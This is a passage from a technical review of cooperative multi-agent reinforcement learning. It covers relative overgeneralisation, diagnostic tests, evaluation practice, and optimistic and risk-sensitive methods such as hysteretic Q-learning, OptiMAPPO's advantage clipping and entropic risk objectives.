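This part is well established, since it follows the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mean-Field Subsampling* (2026) uses a version of it as a stopping rule. The two sides of a team take turns learning a best response, and training ends when the estimated gain is within the margin of error. In a large task, though, failing to find a better policy doesn't prove that none exists.

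If no agent can gain by changing its action alone, the next step is to change several agents' actions together. At (B, B), the best single change loses 1 but moving both agents to A gains 4, so the team is at a suboptimal equilibrium. Ten agents with five actions each have 40 single changes, 720 changes by pairs and almost 9.8 million joint changes in all, so it makes sense to start with agents that must act together, such as two standing beside the same box.

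The result doesn't show how the team got there, because its initial policies may already have favoured the worse equilibrium. Early training data can help, since one can compare the average return that followed each action with the best return. A low average with a high best return, as for action A in the climbing game, suggests relative overgeneralisation, unless the high return was a lucky draw from a random reward. This use of training data is a proposal based on Panait and colleagues' plots of average and maximum rewards.

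### Restarting from the good solution

The third check is to train the actors to imitate the good solution, fit the critic to the resulting data while the actors stay fixed, and then resume normal training. Without the critic step, inaccurate advantage estimates could push the team away from a solution it would otherwise keep.

If the team stays, the method can hold the good solution but not reach it. Both relative overgeneralisation and sparse reward fit this result. If the team drifts away, there may be too much exploration, or an agent may be able to gain by leaving. In the penalty game, for example, the optimal actions remain best replies only while each agent explores less than

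$$\varepsilon = \frac{30}{22 - k}$$

of the time. At k = -100, this is about 25%.

Restarting from partly cooperative policies gives more detail, because it shows how much cooperation the team needs before training leads it to full cooperation. Shcherbinin and colleagues' grid of 441 starting policies is a precedent, but using restarts to diagnose a stalled team is a proposal.

### Lowering the miscoordination penalty

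The last check is to repeat training with a smaller penalty for failed cooperation. Researchers already vary this penalty, k, in the penalty game. With uniform starting policies, the return in that game should jump from 2 to 10 per round as k rises above -8.

A team at the safe equilibrium (B, B) hardly ever incurs the penalty, so reducing the penalty has almost no direct effect on its return, and any jump in return must come from changed behaviour. If the team is still making failed attempts, a smaller penalty will raise its return even if its behaviour stays the same. In that case, it is better to count successful joint actions or score both teams with the original rewards.

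The absence of a jump is weaker evidence. If zeros replace the -30 entries in the climbing game, actions A and C have the same expected payoff for agent 1 when its partner chooses actions uniformly at random. Wei and Luke's game has no penalties to reduce.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Results that point to it |
|---|---|
| Unfinished training | An agent can still gain by changing its policy alone. |
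| Relative overgeneralisation | Only a joint change brings a gain, the good solution survives a restart, and its actions had low average but high best returns early in training. |
| Sparse reward | The good solution survives a restart, but the agents almost never found it during training. |
| Poor credit assignment | Each agent learns its part while its partners stay fixed at the good solution, but the team drifts when all agents learn at once. |
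| A critic that cannot represent the payoffs | The critic still misjudges the good joint action after training on many examples of it. |
| A clash between equally good equilibria | Each agent chooses an action from an optimal equilibrium, but not always the same equilibrium. |

Only the first row follows from a definition. The others are proposed readings, and a team can have more than one of these problems.

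Capture Target, a task in the benchmark by Papadopoulos and colleagues, is a useful contrast because its reward is sparse but a failed attempt is no worse than not trying. Agents receive 1 for catching their targets simultaneously and 0 at every other step. Successful joint actions are much harder to discover in large teams. Christianos and colleagues estimate that ten agents in a 20-by-20 grid could face 10<sup>26</sup> states, with about a million joint actions in each. Penalties can also make the reward sparser, because agents that learn to avoid failed attempts stop producing the occasional success.

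Christianos and colleagues also report a probable case of a critic that could not represent the payoffs. One version of their method adds up values for individual agents and pairs of agents. It solved the two-agent climbing game but not the three-agent one, where the best reward depends on all three actions at once.

A clash between equilibria occurred in Friends-QL, a Q-learning method in which each agent assumes its partner will make the best reply. In the penalty game, its teams either reached an optimum or received -100. Garrido-Merchán points out that treating a shared-reward game as one decision over joint actions preserves the optimal value but loses the information about which optimum each agent will choose. A fixed tie-breaking rule should end a clash immediately, but it would not help a team that prefers B.

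### Larger tasks that contain the trap

These tasks extend the problem beyond matrices:

| Task | Reward for cooperating | Result of trying alone | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging, penalised | 1 | -0.6 | Leave the food, for 0 |
| Boulder Push | 0.1 per push and 1 at the goal | -0.1 | Leave the boulder, for 0 |
| Box Pushing | 100 for the large box | -10 | Deliver a small box, for 10 |
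| Capture Target | 1 | 0 | Keep moving, for 0 |

In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid and collect food, and some food needs several agents at once. Christianos and colleagues give every agent -0.6 after a failed attempt. Suppose two agents stand beside food that needs both, and one agent's partner forages with probability $p$. Counting only the immediate reward, foraging is worth $p - 0.6(1-p)$ to that agent and any other action is worth $-0.6p$. Foraging is better only if $p$ exceeds 3/11, or about 27%. If the partner chooses at random among four moves and foraging, $p$ is only 20%, so each agent first learns to leave the food alone. Without the penalty, any chance of success would make foraging worthwhile.

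An average return can hide this problem. In a version with three agents, MAPPO scored about 0.6 out of 1, which Christianos and colleagues attributed to failures on food that needed all three agents. Reporting results separately by the number of agents required would show it.

*Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced Boulder Push, in which all agents must push a boulder from the correct side at the same time. With a penalty of -0.1 for pushing alone, an ordinary push has a positive expected immediate reward only if the partner joins in more than a third of the time, or more than half the time if only the lone pusher is penalised. A partner that is in position and picks one of four directions at random joins in 25% of the time. The last push also earns the reward of 1, so the partner needs to join in only about 8% of the time.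 Relative overgeneralisation is therefore strongest far from the goal, before the critic has learned that early pushes lead to the final reward.

The Box Pushing rewards in the table come from *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The penalty for one failed push is as large as the reward for a small box, and delivering any box ends the episode. Each agent sees only the cell in front of it, so a failure may be due to missing information as well as relative overgeneralisation. Zhao and colleagues use a penalised version of the related Push-Box task.

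*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets up relative overgeneralisation in navigation tasks by penalising the team when only one agent is near the target. It also includes a game where agents must cross a wide area of zero reward to reach the optimum, which is closer to a test of sparse reward.

Counting attempts as well as successes helps in all these tasks. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) reports that MAPPO and independent Q-learning had nearly equal returns in a two-agent foraging task, 0.984 and 0.994, but Q-learning had 65% fewer failed attempts to load food. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots rarely got in each other's way but made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while IPPO's robots interfered with each other more and made 2.7. Few failures may therefore mean that the agents have stopped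 trying, as they would at a safe equilibrium.

### Does the task require cooperation?

A shared reward doesn't guarantee that agents need each other. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) distinguish tasks where at least one successful solution involves cooperation from tasks where every successful solution does. They use a grid world where agents must get past laser beams to reach exits. An agent of the same colour as a beam can block it safely and let a teammate through.

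Molinghen and colleagues translate a layout and a time limit into a logical formula, then use a solver to look for a solution without cooperation. If none exists but the layout can be solved with cooperation, the layout requires cooperation within that time limit.

They then tested five algorithms on layouts that the agents had not seen in training. When the task could be solved without cooperation, training on 500 layouts instead of one raised the average share of agents that reached an exit from 31% to 81%, and whole teams succeeded up to 79% of the time. When cooperation was necessary, at most 29% of agents reached an exit on average, and whole teams succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Rewards for individual exits can therefore make a team look partly competent when it almost never completes the task.

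These failures may have a cause other than relative overgeneralisation. Blocking a laser earns no direct reward, so the agents may not have discovered its value. However, an agent that reaches an exit must stay there and can no longer help elsewhere, so leaving early may be a safe option. Deviation and restart tests could help distinguish between these explanations.

Box Pushing requires cooperation if success means earning 100, but not if delivering any box counts as success. A certificate is therefore useful for studying relative overgeneralisation only if success means reaching the optimal equilibrium.

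### How many runs, and what to report

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers and found that a third gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They propose these defaults:

- Ten independent training runs per method.
- Two million training steps for off-policy methods and 20 million for on-policy methods.
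- An evaluation over 32 episodes every 10,000 steps.
- A final evaluation over 320 episodes with the best joint policy found during training.
- Interquartile means across tasks, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, with 95% bootstrap confidence intervals.

These are good general defaults, but some of them can hide relative overgeneralisation, because runs often end at a few distinct outcomes. If two of ten runs in the climbing game reach the optimum of 275 and eight stop at 175, the interquartile mean for that task is 175, which doesn't reflect the two successes. Gorsane and colleagues also scale each task's scores between the lowest and highest returns among the methods compared, so the best method scores 1 even if every method misses the optimum. Scaling by the known optimum avoids this.

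Reporting how many runs ended at each joint action is clearer. If all five runs fail, an exact 95% interval for the true success rate still extends up to 52%. If all ten out of ten fail, the upper limit is 31%. When every run succeeds, the lower limit is about 48% with five runs and about 69% with ten.

The choice of tasks can also change the conclusion. When Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed an earlier StarCraft comparison, QMIX beat VDN across all 14 maps, but the difference disappeared on a subset of six maps. Researchers should therefore fix the tasks and penalty levels before comparing algorithms. They should also report the starting policies, the exploration schedule and whether agents share a network, because papers disagree about MAPPO in the penalty game.

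### How much noise makes the safe equilibrium better?

A better equilibrium is worth less if agents can't carry it out reliably. Suppose each agent independently acts uniformly at random with probability $e$ and otherwise takes its intended action. Let $r_{ij}$ be the reward for the intended joint action, $R_i$ the average of its row, $C_j$ the average of its column and $M$ the average of the whole table. The expected reward is

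$$(1-e)^2 r_{ij} + e(1-e)(R_i + C_j) + e^2 M.$$

The last term is the same for every intended joint action. One can therefore drop it and divide the rest by $1-e$, which leaves a score for comparing joint actions whenever $e$ is below 1:

$$S_{ij} = (1-e)\,r_{ij} + e(R_i + C_j).$$

In the penalty game, each optimal action averages $(10+k)/3$ against a random partner, and B averages 2/3. The scores are therefore

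$$S_{AC} = 10(1-e) + \frac{2e(10+k)}{3}, \qquad S_{BB} = 2(1-e) + \frac{4e}{3}.$$

Setting them equal gives

$$e = \frac{12}{4-k}.$$

| k | Noise above which (B, B) is better |
|---|---|
| -25 | 12/29, or 41.4% |
| -50 | 2/9, or 22.2% |
| -75 | 12/79, or 15.2% |
| -100 | 3/26, or 11.5% |

A random choice matches the intended action a third of the time, so with 11.5% noise each agent departs from its intended action on about 7.7% of steps, which is the rate to compare with observed mistakes.

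At k = -100, the optimal actions remain best replies to each other up to about 25% noise. Between 11.5% and 25% noise, both agents would do better at (B, B), but neither would gain by switching away from the optimum on its own, so a team can also get stuck at an equilibrium that is too risky.

The climbing game gives a different result:

| Intended joint action | Score |
|---|---|
| (A, A) | $11 - 71e/3$ |
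| (B, B) | $7 - 61e/3$ |
| (C, B) | $6 - 8e$ |
| (C, C) | $5 + e/3$ |

The optimum (A, A) beats the safe equilibrium (B, B) by $4 - 10e/3$, which is positive at every noise level short of fully random play. But (C, C), which is an equilibrium only when noise is high enough, overtakes (A, A) when $e$ exceeds 1/4. Comparing only (A, A) and (B, B) would therefore miss the best choice for a very noisy team.

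Noise matters when deciding whether to leave the safe equilibrium only if it remains after training. If agents explore only during training, their exploration is not a reason to accept the safe equilibrium's lower return.

### Unfamiliar partners and strategic risk aversion

An unfamiliar partner may be consistent but follow a different convention. Suppose separately trained teams in the penalty game are equally likely to settle on either optimum. If agents from different teams are paired, their average reward is $(10+k)/2$, which is -45 at k = -100. Agents that all learned B would receive 2 every time, so the safe equilibrium is better for these pairings whenever k is below -6.

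Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, argue for building this kind of caution into training. Their agents maximise

$$U_i^\tau = \inf_p \left\{\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim p}[u_i] + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, \pi_{-i})\right\}.$$

Here $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff, and an imaginary adversary replaces the partners' policy $\pi_{-i}$ with a harmful alternative $p$. The KL term measures how far $p$ is from $\pi_{-i}$ and limits the adversary to plausible changes. A higher $\tau$ allows larger changes and makes the agent more cautious.

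Qu and colleagues study games in which agents share a reward but each is penalised for its own effort. This gives each agent an incentive to free-ride by leaving the work to its partner. A risk-averse agent allows for the possibility that its partner will stop working, so it contributes more itself. Qu and colleagues prove that greater risk aversion increases the expected shared reward in one class of games with continuous actions. In symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, enough risk aversion rules out any given level of free-riding.

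The SRPO algorithm adds an adversary to IPPO. In a modified Overcooked task, IPPO learned to free-ride in all 30 training runs, while SRPO's agents shared the work and earned higher rewards. In a chasing game, SRPO's agents performed slightly worse with their training partners, but their performance dropped much less with new ones. In a debate task where pairs of language models solved maths problems together, SRPO raised the share of problems that both models solved for all six pairs tested. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%, and the other five pairs gained between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

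This is good evidence for risk aversion when agents meet new partners or can avoid effort. It doesn't show that caution helps a team choose between equilibria. The first theorem concerns games with essentially one equilibrium, and the second says nothing useful about a fully shared reward, where there are no private costs. Applying the same formula to the stag hunt shows the danger. An agent prefers A only if the odds that its partner plays A, $p/(1-p)$, exceed

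$$(1 + e^{-\tau})\,e^{3\tau},$$

where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. The required probability is 66.7% without risk aversion, 87.8% at $\tau = 0.5$ and 96.5% at $\tau = 1$. Caution therefore makes the trap worse. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) describes a related approach as a trade-off between optimality and robustness, which fits this example better than a promise of robustness at no cost.

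Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for optimism instead, saying that risk aversion often leads cooperative teams to suboptimal equilibria. In their small grid-world example, the best location brings a penalty of -10 if one agent strays, while a worse location is less sensitive to mistakes. An ordinary learner spent most of its time at the worse location, and an optimistic learner spent most of its time at the best. Reversing the sign of $\tau$ in the stag hunt has a similar effect. At $\tau = -1$, an agent prefers A if its partner plays A more than 15.6% of the time.

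Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under their optimistic objective, a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. For deterministic policies, the objective equals the ordinary return, so optimism during training need not make the final team risk-seeking. But the safe equilibrium is also a stationary point, so the theorem does not guarantee that the team will leave it.

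Risk-seeking training need not produce reckless actions either. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) reports a near-optimal policy for a task in which two agents must drill some sites together but are penalised heavily for drilling sites that only need sampling.

The disagreement over optimism and risk aversion is largely about which partners an agent should expect. Optimism makes sense when partners will stop making mistakes as they learn, and risk aversion when mistakes or unfamiliar conventions will remain. A team that trains and works together with little noise usually has good reason to leave the safe equilibrium. If agents will work with partners they did not train with, it is better to test both the optimal and the safe policy with partners from separate training runs and compare each policy's average and worst returns.

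## Making updates optimistic: clipped advantages and risk-seeking objectives

Optimistic methods give an action's good outcomes more weight than a plain average would. This can lead a team to (A, A) in the climbing game, but success depends on easily overlooked details, especially the baseline that separates good outcomes from bad ones. Random rewards are the other main difficulty, because an optimistic agent can favour a poor joint action that sometimes gets a high reward by chance.

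Figures for the matrix games again come directly from the payoffs unless the text names a source.

### Optimism in Q-learning

Researchers first built optimism into Q-learning. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller introduced in 2000, an agent raises its estimate of an action's value when the reward is higher than expected and leaves it unchanged when the reward is lower. The estimate rises towards the highest reward the action has produced, so both agents in the climbing game come to value A at 11, above B and C.

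Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2007), in *Hysteretic Q-Learning*, softened this rule by using two learning rates:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \begin{cases}\lambda_+\,\delta & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ \lambda_-\,\delta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \delta = r - Q(a).$$

They set the rate for increases to 0.1 and the rate for decreases to 0.01. Against a partner that acts at random, a value then settles where the increases and the weakened decreases cancel out. For action A, with rewards of 11, -30 and 0, this means

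$$11 - Q = 0.1\,\bigl[(Q + 30) + Q\bigr],$$

which gives a value of 6.67. The same calculation for the other actions shows why the method works in this game:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, ordinary average | -6.33 | -7.67 | 3.67 |
| Agent 1, hysteretic value | 6.67 | 3.33 | 5.42 |
| Agent 2, ordinary average | -6.33 | -5.67 | 1.67 |
| Agent 2, hysteretic value | 6.67 | 4.76 | 4.17 |

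Matignon and colleagues ran 3,000 trials per method, each with 7,500 repetitions of the game. The table shows how often the last joint action was optimal:

| Method | Climbing game | Penalty game, k = -100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary independent Q-learning | 12.1% | 64% |
| Distributed Q-learning | 95.8% | 50.6% |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Distributed Q-learning fails in half of the penalty-game trials because actions A and C both have a best reward of 10, and each agent picks one without considering the other's choice. Hysteretic agents still learn a little from each mismatch, enough to settle on the same optimum. Ordinary Q-learning can do better than its 64% here, since it reached 97% with hand-tuned exploration in a later survey by the same researchers.

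Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes, the agent keeps a temperature $T$ for each history-action pair and applies a negative update with probability $e^{-KT}$, where $K$ is a constant. With $K = 1$, it applies about 5% of negative updates at a temperature of 3 and about 90% at 0.1. The temperature falls each time the agent updates that pair, so the value estimates for familiar actions end up as ordinary averages while those for rarely tried actions stay optimistic.

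### Why optimism inflates values in deep Q-learning

In a task with many steps, a Q-learner's target is the reward plus its own estimate of the best value available next. When that estimate comes from a neural network, some values are too high by chance, and taking the maximum tends to select them. Ordinary learning corrects these overestimates when later results are lower than predicted, but an optimistic learner weakens those corrections.

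Suppose the target is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. An ordinary learner's errors cancel out, but a hysteretic learner with the rates above settles on an estimate 0.82 too high. Each later state's value has the same bias, so with a discount of 0.99, the total error could reach about 82 in a task that never ends.

Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in Overcooked, where they trained a hysteretic deep Q-network with three degrees of optimism. In both kitchens they examined, the most optimistic setting had the highest value estimates and the worst performance. Overestimation remains a concern in multi-agent Q-learning generally, and the 2026 method *QSIM* aims to reduce it.

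### Clipping the advantage

OptiMAPPO, by Zhao and colleagues, applies optimism to the actors only. The critic learns from good and bad outcomes as usual. Before the actors update, the method sets every negative advantage to zero, which takes about one line of code. A more general version only shrinks the negative advantages:

$$A' = \max(\eta A,\ A), \qquad 0 \le \eta \le 1.$$

Setting $\eta$ to 0 gives full clipping, and 1 gives ordinary MAPPO. Because the critic's training doesn't change, the optimism cannot feed back into the value estimates as it does in deep Q-learning.

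These are agent 1's mean advantages in the first step of the climbing game, with uniform policies and a baseline of -3.44, the true expected reward:

| Agent 1's action | Ordinary | Fully clipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | -2.89 | 5.96 |
| B | -4.22 | 4.63 |
| C | 7.11 | 7.11 |

Clipping sets A's advantage of -26.56 to zero and leaves C unchanged, because C's three advantages are all positive. C's lead over A in the average update falls from 10.0 to 1.15, so the update still favours C. With partial clipping, the lead is $1.15 + 8.85\eta$, or 2.9 at $\eta = 0.2$ and 8.2 at $\eta = 0.8$.

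Hysteretic learning puts A ahead when it reduces the weight of worse-than-expected rewards by a comparable amount, as the earlier table shows. A hysteretic agent compares each reward with the value of the action that produced it, and A's value can stay high. OptiMAPPO instead compares every reward with one average for the whole team.

### How the baseline affects the outcome

In an ordinary policy gradient, the baseline changes the noise but not the average direction of the update. Clipping removes this protection, because the baseline now determines which outcomes count at all. The table gives the mean clipped advantages for uniform policies when the baseline takes different values:

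| Baseline | Agent 1: A, B, C | Agent 2: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| -3.44 | 5.96, 4.63, 7.11 | 5.96, 6.63, 5.11 |
| 0 | 3.67, 2.33, 3.67 | 3.67, 4.33, 1.67 |
| 5 | 2.00, 0.67, 0.33 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.33, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.33, 0.00, 0.00 |

With a low baseline, even a reward of 0 produces a positive advantage, so updates reinforce the safest actions most. As the baseline rises past 5, 6 and 7, the cells (C, C), (C, B) and (B, B) stop producing positive advantages in turn. Above 7, only (A, A) still produces one, so every update that has any effect makes both agents more likely to play A.

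The agents must still be playing A by then. With clipping, failed attempts at A don't lower its probability, but an agent's action probabilities must add up to 1, so each success with B or C makes A slightly less likely. If the agents almost never play A, they have hardly any (A, A) samples to learn from.

With an accurate critic, this is a real obstacle, because the expected reward can exceed 7 only if the team already plays (A, A) fairly often. One calculation starts from uniform policies and follows the average clipped update in small steps, keeping the baseline equal to the expected reward throughout. Agent 1 first moves to C and agent 2 to B. Agent 1 then moves to B as well, so the team ends at (B, B), as it does without clipping.

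The team also stays there. If each agent plays A 1% of the time and B otherwise, the failed attempts reduce the expected reward to 6.27, so (B, B) now has a positive advantage of 0.73. Agent 1's mean clipped advantage is 0.72 for B and only 0.05 for A. Clipping discards the direct penalty for a failed attempt, but the failure still lowers the baseline, which makes the safe equilibrium look better than average.

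If the baseline stays at 0 instead, the same calculation ends at (A, A). Agent 2 leans towards B at first, but both agents soon play A often enough that it has the highest mean for each agent. With any fixed baseline from 2 to 11, no action has a higher mean than A from the start.

### Why OptiMAPPO reached 275

Zhao and colleagues report that OptiMAPPO finds the optimum in the repeated climbing and penalty games. It scored 275 in the climbing game, where MAPPO scored 175, and 250 in the penalty game with k ≤ -25, where MAPPO scored 50. Two general exploration methods they tested on the same games did no better than MAPPO.

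The way they calculated the advantage may explain why these results are better than an accurate baseline would predict. The agents see the same constant observation in every round, so the critic gives the same value $\hat V$ before and after each action. Zhao and colleagues computed advantages from single steps in these games, which gives

$$A = r + \gamma \hat V - \hat V = r - (1-\gamma)\hat V$$

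in every round except the last. With a discount of 0.99, the baseline is only 1% of $\hat V$. The clip then mainly removes negative rewards, instead of rewards below the team's average.

This would also explain the penalty game results. At k = -100, the true expected reward under uniform policies is -19.8, and clipping against that baseline puts B ahead of A by 20.4 to 16.5. Clipping against a baseline of 0 puts A and C ahead, at 3.33 each to B's 0.67. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation, and other details such as sampling noise or rescaled advantages could also have helped. Their scores are good evidence that the algorithm works in these games, but not that clipping would work equally well with an accurate state value. Anyone who applies the method elsewhere should record the baseline as well as the return.

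### What the fixed-point proof covers

Zhao and colleagues prove that an optimal policy is a fixed point of the clipped update. They split a policy-gradient step into two operations. The first reweights the policy's actions, here by their clipped advantages, and the second finds the closest policy that the network can represent. At an optimal policy no action has a positive advantage, so every clipped advantage is zero and the update leaves the policy unchanged.

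The proposition therefore shows that clipping won't push a team away from an optimum it has already found. It does not prove that training will reach the optimum or that no other fixed points exist. A team that always plays (B, B) expects a reward of 7 and gets 7, so its advantage is zero and its policy doesn't change either. The same is true at (C, C), which is not even an equilibrium.

The proof also assumes full clipping, because it uses the clipped advantages as weights in a probability distribution. When $\eta$ is above zero, negative values remain, and these cannot be probability weights.

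### Results on larger tasks

According to the paper's abstract, OptiMAPPO outperformed strong baselines on 13 of 19 tasks and matched them on the rest. The 19 tasks appear to include the two matrix games, since the larger benchmarks comprise 11 simulated-robot tasks and six Overcooked layouts.

The clearest behavioural evidence comes from an Overcooked layout with a narrow corridor, where agents can block each other. HAPPO learned to leave all deliveries to one agent. OptiMAPPO's agents learned to circle the kitchen and share the work, which was faster. Moving from HAPPO's plausible, safe strategy to this better one requires both agents to change.

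On Humanoid Standup, where 17 agents control one simulated body, the other methods' returns fluctuated during training while OptiMAPPO's rose more steadily. Zhao and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to relative overgeneralisation, but unstable updates could explain them just as well, and a team trapped at a safe equilibrium would usually have flat returns.

OptiMAPPO had higher average returns than FACMAC on the robot tasks, but FACMAC's returns varied much more between runs. On a running robot with three agents, FACMAC's returns had a standard deviation of 4,229, compared with 407 for OptiMAPPO. Some FACMAC runs were therefore probably competitive, and failed runs may partly explain its low averages.

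Comparing degrees of optimism is more informative because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. On a running robot whose six joints were separate agents, performance improved steadily as $\eta$ fell from 0.8 to 0. In the corridor layout, $\eta = 0.8$ worked as well as full clipping. Such mild optimism would remove less than a fifth of C's lead in the climbing game, so the corridor layout probably contains a much weaker trap, or clipping helps there for another reason.

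One such reason is known from work with single agents. PPO-CMA, a method Zhao and colleagues cite, clips or reverses negative advantages because ordinary PPO can reduce a policy's randomness too early. A useful control experiment would apply the same clipping to a single controller that moves all of the robot's joints. If the gain were equally large, relative overgeneralisation could not explain it.

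OptiMAPPO initially learned more slowly than the other methods on the robot tasks, because clipping the advantages discards the information in negative ones. The delay was less noticeable in Overcooked, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is because each batch held enough data for the smaller task. A comparison that stops early could therefore favour MAPPO even if OptiMAPPO would finish higher. Clipping the advantages also improved MAA2C on the six-agent running robot, so the benefit doesn't depend on PPO's update.

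### A risk-seeking objective

The 2025 framework by Zhang and colleagues derives optimism from an explicit objective. For a single decision, the team maximises

$$V_\beta(\pi) = \max_{\hat\pi}\Bigl\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi,\pi)\Bigr\} = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[e^{\beta r}\bigr].$$

The first form evaluates the policy $\pi$ as if the agents could shift to a better policy $\hat\pi$, with a penalty for the difference between the two. This is close to the objective of Qu and colleagues, but it uses a helpful deviation instead of an adversary. The second form, the entropic risk measure, is easier to calculate. A higher $\beta$ means more optimism, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the objective becomes the ordinary expected reward.

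At $\beta = 0.5$ and against a uniform partner, agent 1's action A has an optimistic value of 8.81, compared with an ordinary average of -6.33. The value of action C rises only from 3.67 to 4.81. The calculation for A in effect raises the partner's probability of playing A to 99.6%.

Zhang and colleagues derive the corresponding policy gradient. In a one-shot game it is

$$\nabla V_\beta = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[e^{\beta A}\,\nabla\log\pi(a)\bigr], \qquad A = r - V_\beta.$$

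Every outcome contributes to the update, with a weight that grows exponentially with its advantage. For small $\beta$, the weight $e^{\beta A}/\beta$ is approximately $1/\beta + A$. The constant $1/\beta$ contributes nothing to the gradient on average, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient.

Unlike clipping, this weighting favours the same action whatever the baseline. Since $e^{\beta A} = e^{\beta r}/e^{\beta V_\beta}$, changing the baseline multiplies all the weights by the same number.

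In the first climbing step, agent 1 compares the sum of $e^{\beta r}$ across row A with the sum across row C. Each row contains one reward of 0, which cancels, so A leads when

$$e^{11\beta} + e^{-30\beta} > e^{6\beta} + e^{5\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.12$ the left side is 3.77 and the right side is 3.88, so C is still better than A. At 0.13 they are 4.20 and 4.10, so A is better. The two sides are equal at about 0.125. For agent 2, A becomes the best action at about 0.079, so above 0.125 both agents move towards A from the start.

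The next table compares how often both agents must already play A before A gets the larger average push. It assumes that they mix A with only one other action:

| The other action | Ordinary gradient | Clipping with an accurate baseline | Risk-seeking, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 31.3% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| B | 47.4% | 44.9% | 11.9% |

Clipping helps a good deal against C but hardly at all against B, because a mixture of A and B has such a low expected reward that (B, B) also earns far more than expected. Risk-seeking weights lower both thresholds, and a higher $\beta$ lowers them further. The thresholds never reach zero, because the exponential preserves the order of the payoffs and so (B, B) remains an equilibrium for risk-seeking agents.

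### How well risk-seeking works in practice

To use the objective without a model of the task, each agent learns an exponential value for its own actions. After a reward $r$ and a move to state $s'$, it updates

$$\bar Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\bar Q_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,e^{\beta r}\,Z(s')^{\gamma},$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $Z(s')$ estimates $e^{\beta V_\beta(s')}$. The agent doesn't need to observe its partners' actions, because it averages over them as it samples.

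The grid world in which optimistic agents found the best location was an easy test of this learning rule, since Zhang and colleagues computed all the values exactly there. The harder test used samples. Two agents each control one end of a table and must keep a ball in the middle. These are the final returns over ten random seeds:

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-seeking, $\beta = 0.04$ | 169.2 | 1.6 |
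| Risk-seeking, $\beta = 0.01$ | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Risk-seeking, $\beta = 0.003$ | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The best risk-seeking setting beat hysteretic learning by 1.3 points and ordinary Q-learning by 2.1. Both gaps are only about one and a half times their standard errors, so ten seeds are too few to be confident that either difference is real. The lower spread at $\beta = 0.04$ is encouraging, but it is also estimated from ten runs.

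The task is a weak test of relative overgeneralisation. Matignon and colleagues used it in their 2007 paper and found that ordinary independent Q-learning did only slightly worse than a single learner that controlled both ends. If ordinary agents already balance the ball, a method has little room to show that it can escape a safe equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their method with OptiMAPPO, and they leave combining it with MAPPO to future work.

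The exponential weights also create a numerical problem. At $\beta = 0.5$, the reward of 11 has a weight of 245 and the reward of -30 has a weight of about 0.0000003. For an undiscounted episode of 25 successful rounds, the exponential of the return would be about 5 × 10<sup>59</sup>. A few good samples can dominate a batch, and the numbers can become too large for a computer to store accurately.

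In *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, Granados and Pacheco (2026) explain that noisy, unstable updates had limited earlier methods of this kind to simple tasks. Their off-policy actor-critic avoids storing the exponential values and their gradients directly. Its updates were more stable, and it reliably learned risk-sensitive policies on risky versions of simulated-robot tasks. Those tasks have a single agent, so although the results suggest a way to make risk-seeking teams practical, they do not show that such teams would coordinate better.

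### Random rewards can mislead optimists

Suppose (B, B) in the climbing game gave a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of always 7. Its average reward would be unchanged, so (A, A) would still be the best joint action. But a distributed Q-learner would value B at 14 and A at 11, and would therefore choose B.

Clipping fails more gradually. If the team always plays (B, B) and the baseline is 7, a lucky round has an advantage of 7 and an unlucky one has an advantage of -7. Clipping sets the negative advantage to zero, so B's mean advantage is 3.5 instead of zero. This keeps pushing the team towards B, and only a large share of successful attempts at (A, A) would outweigh it.

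A risk-seeking agent that learns from its own samples has a similar problem. The average weight of (B, B) is now $(e^{14\beta}+1)/2$, which exceeds $e^{11\beta}$ once $\beta$ is above about 0.215. Here, $\beta$ must be high enough for agents to try A but low enough for them not to be misled by lucky rewards. Zhang and colleagues derive their learning rule by assuming that an action always leads to the same next state, which avoids part of this difficulty.

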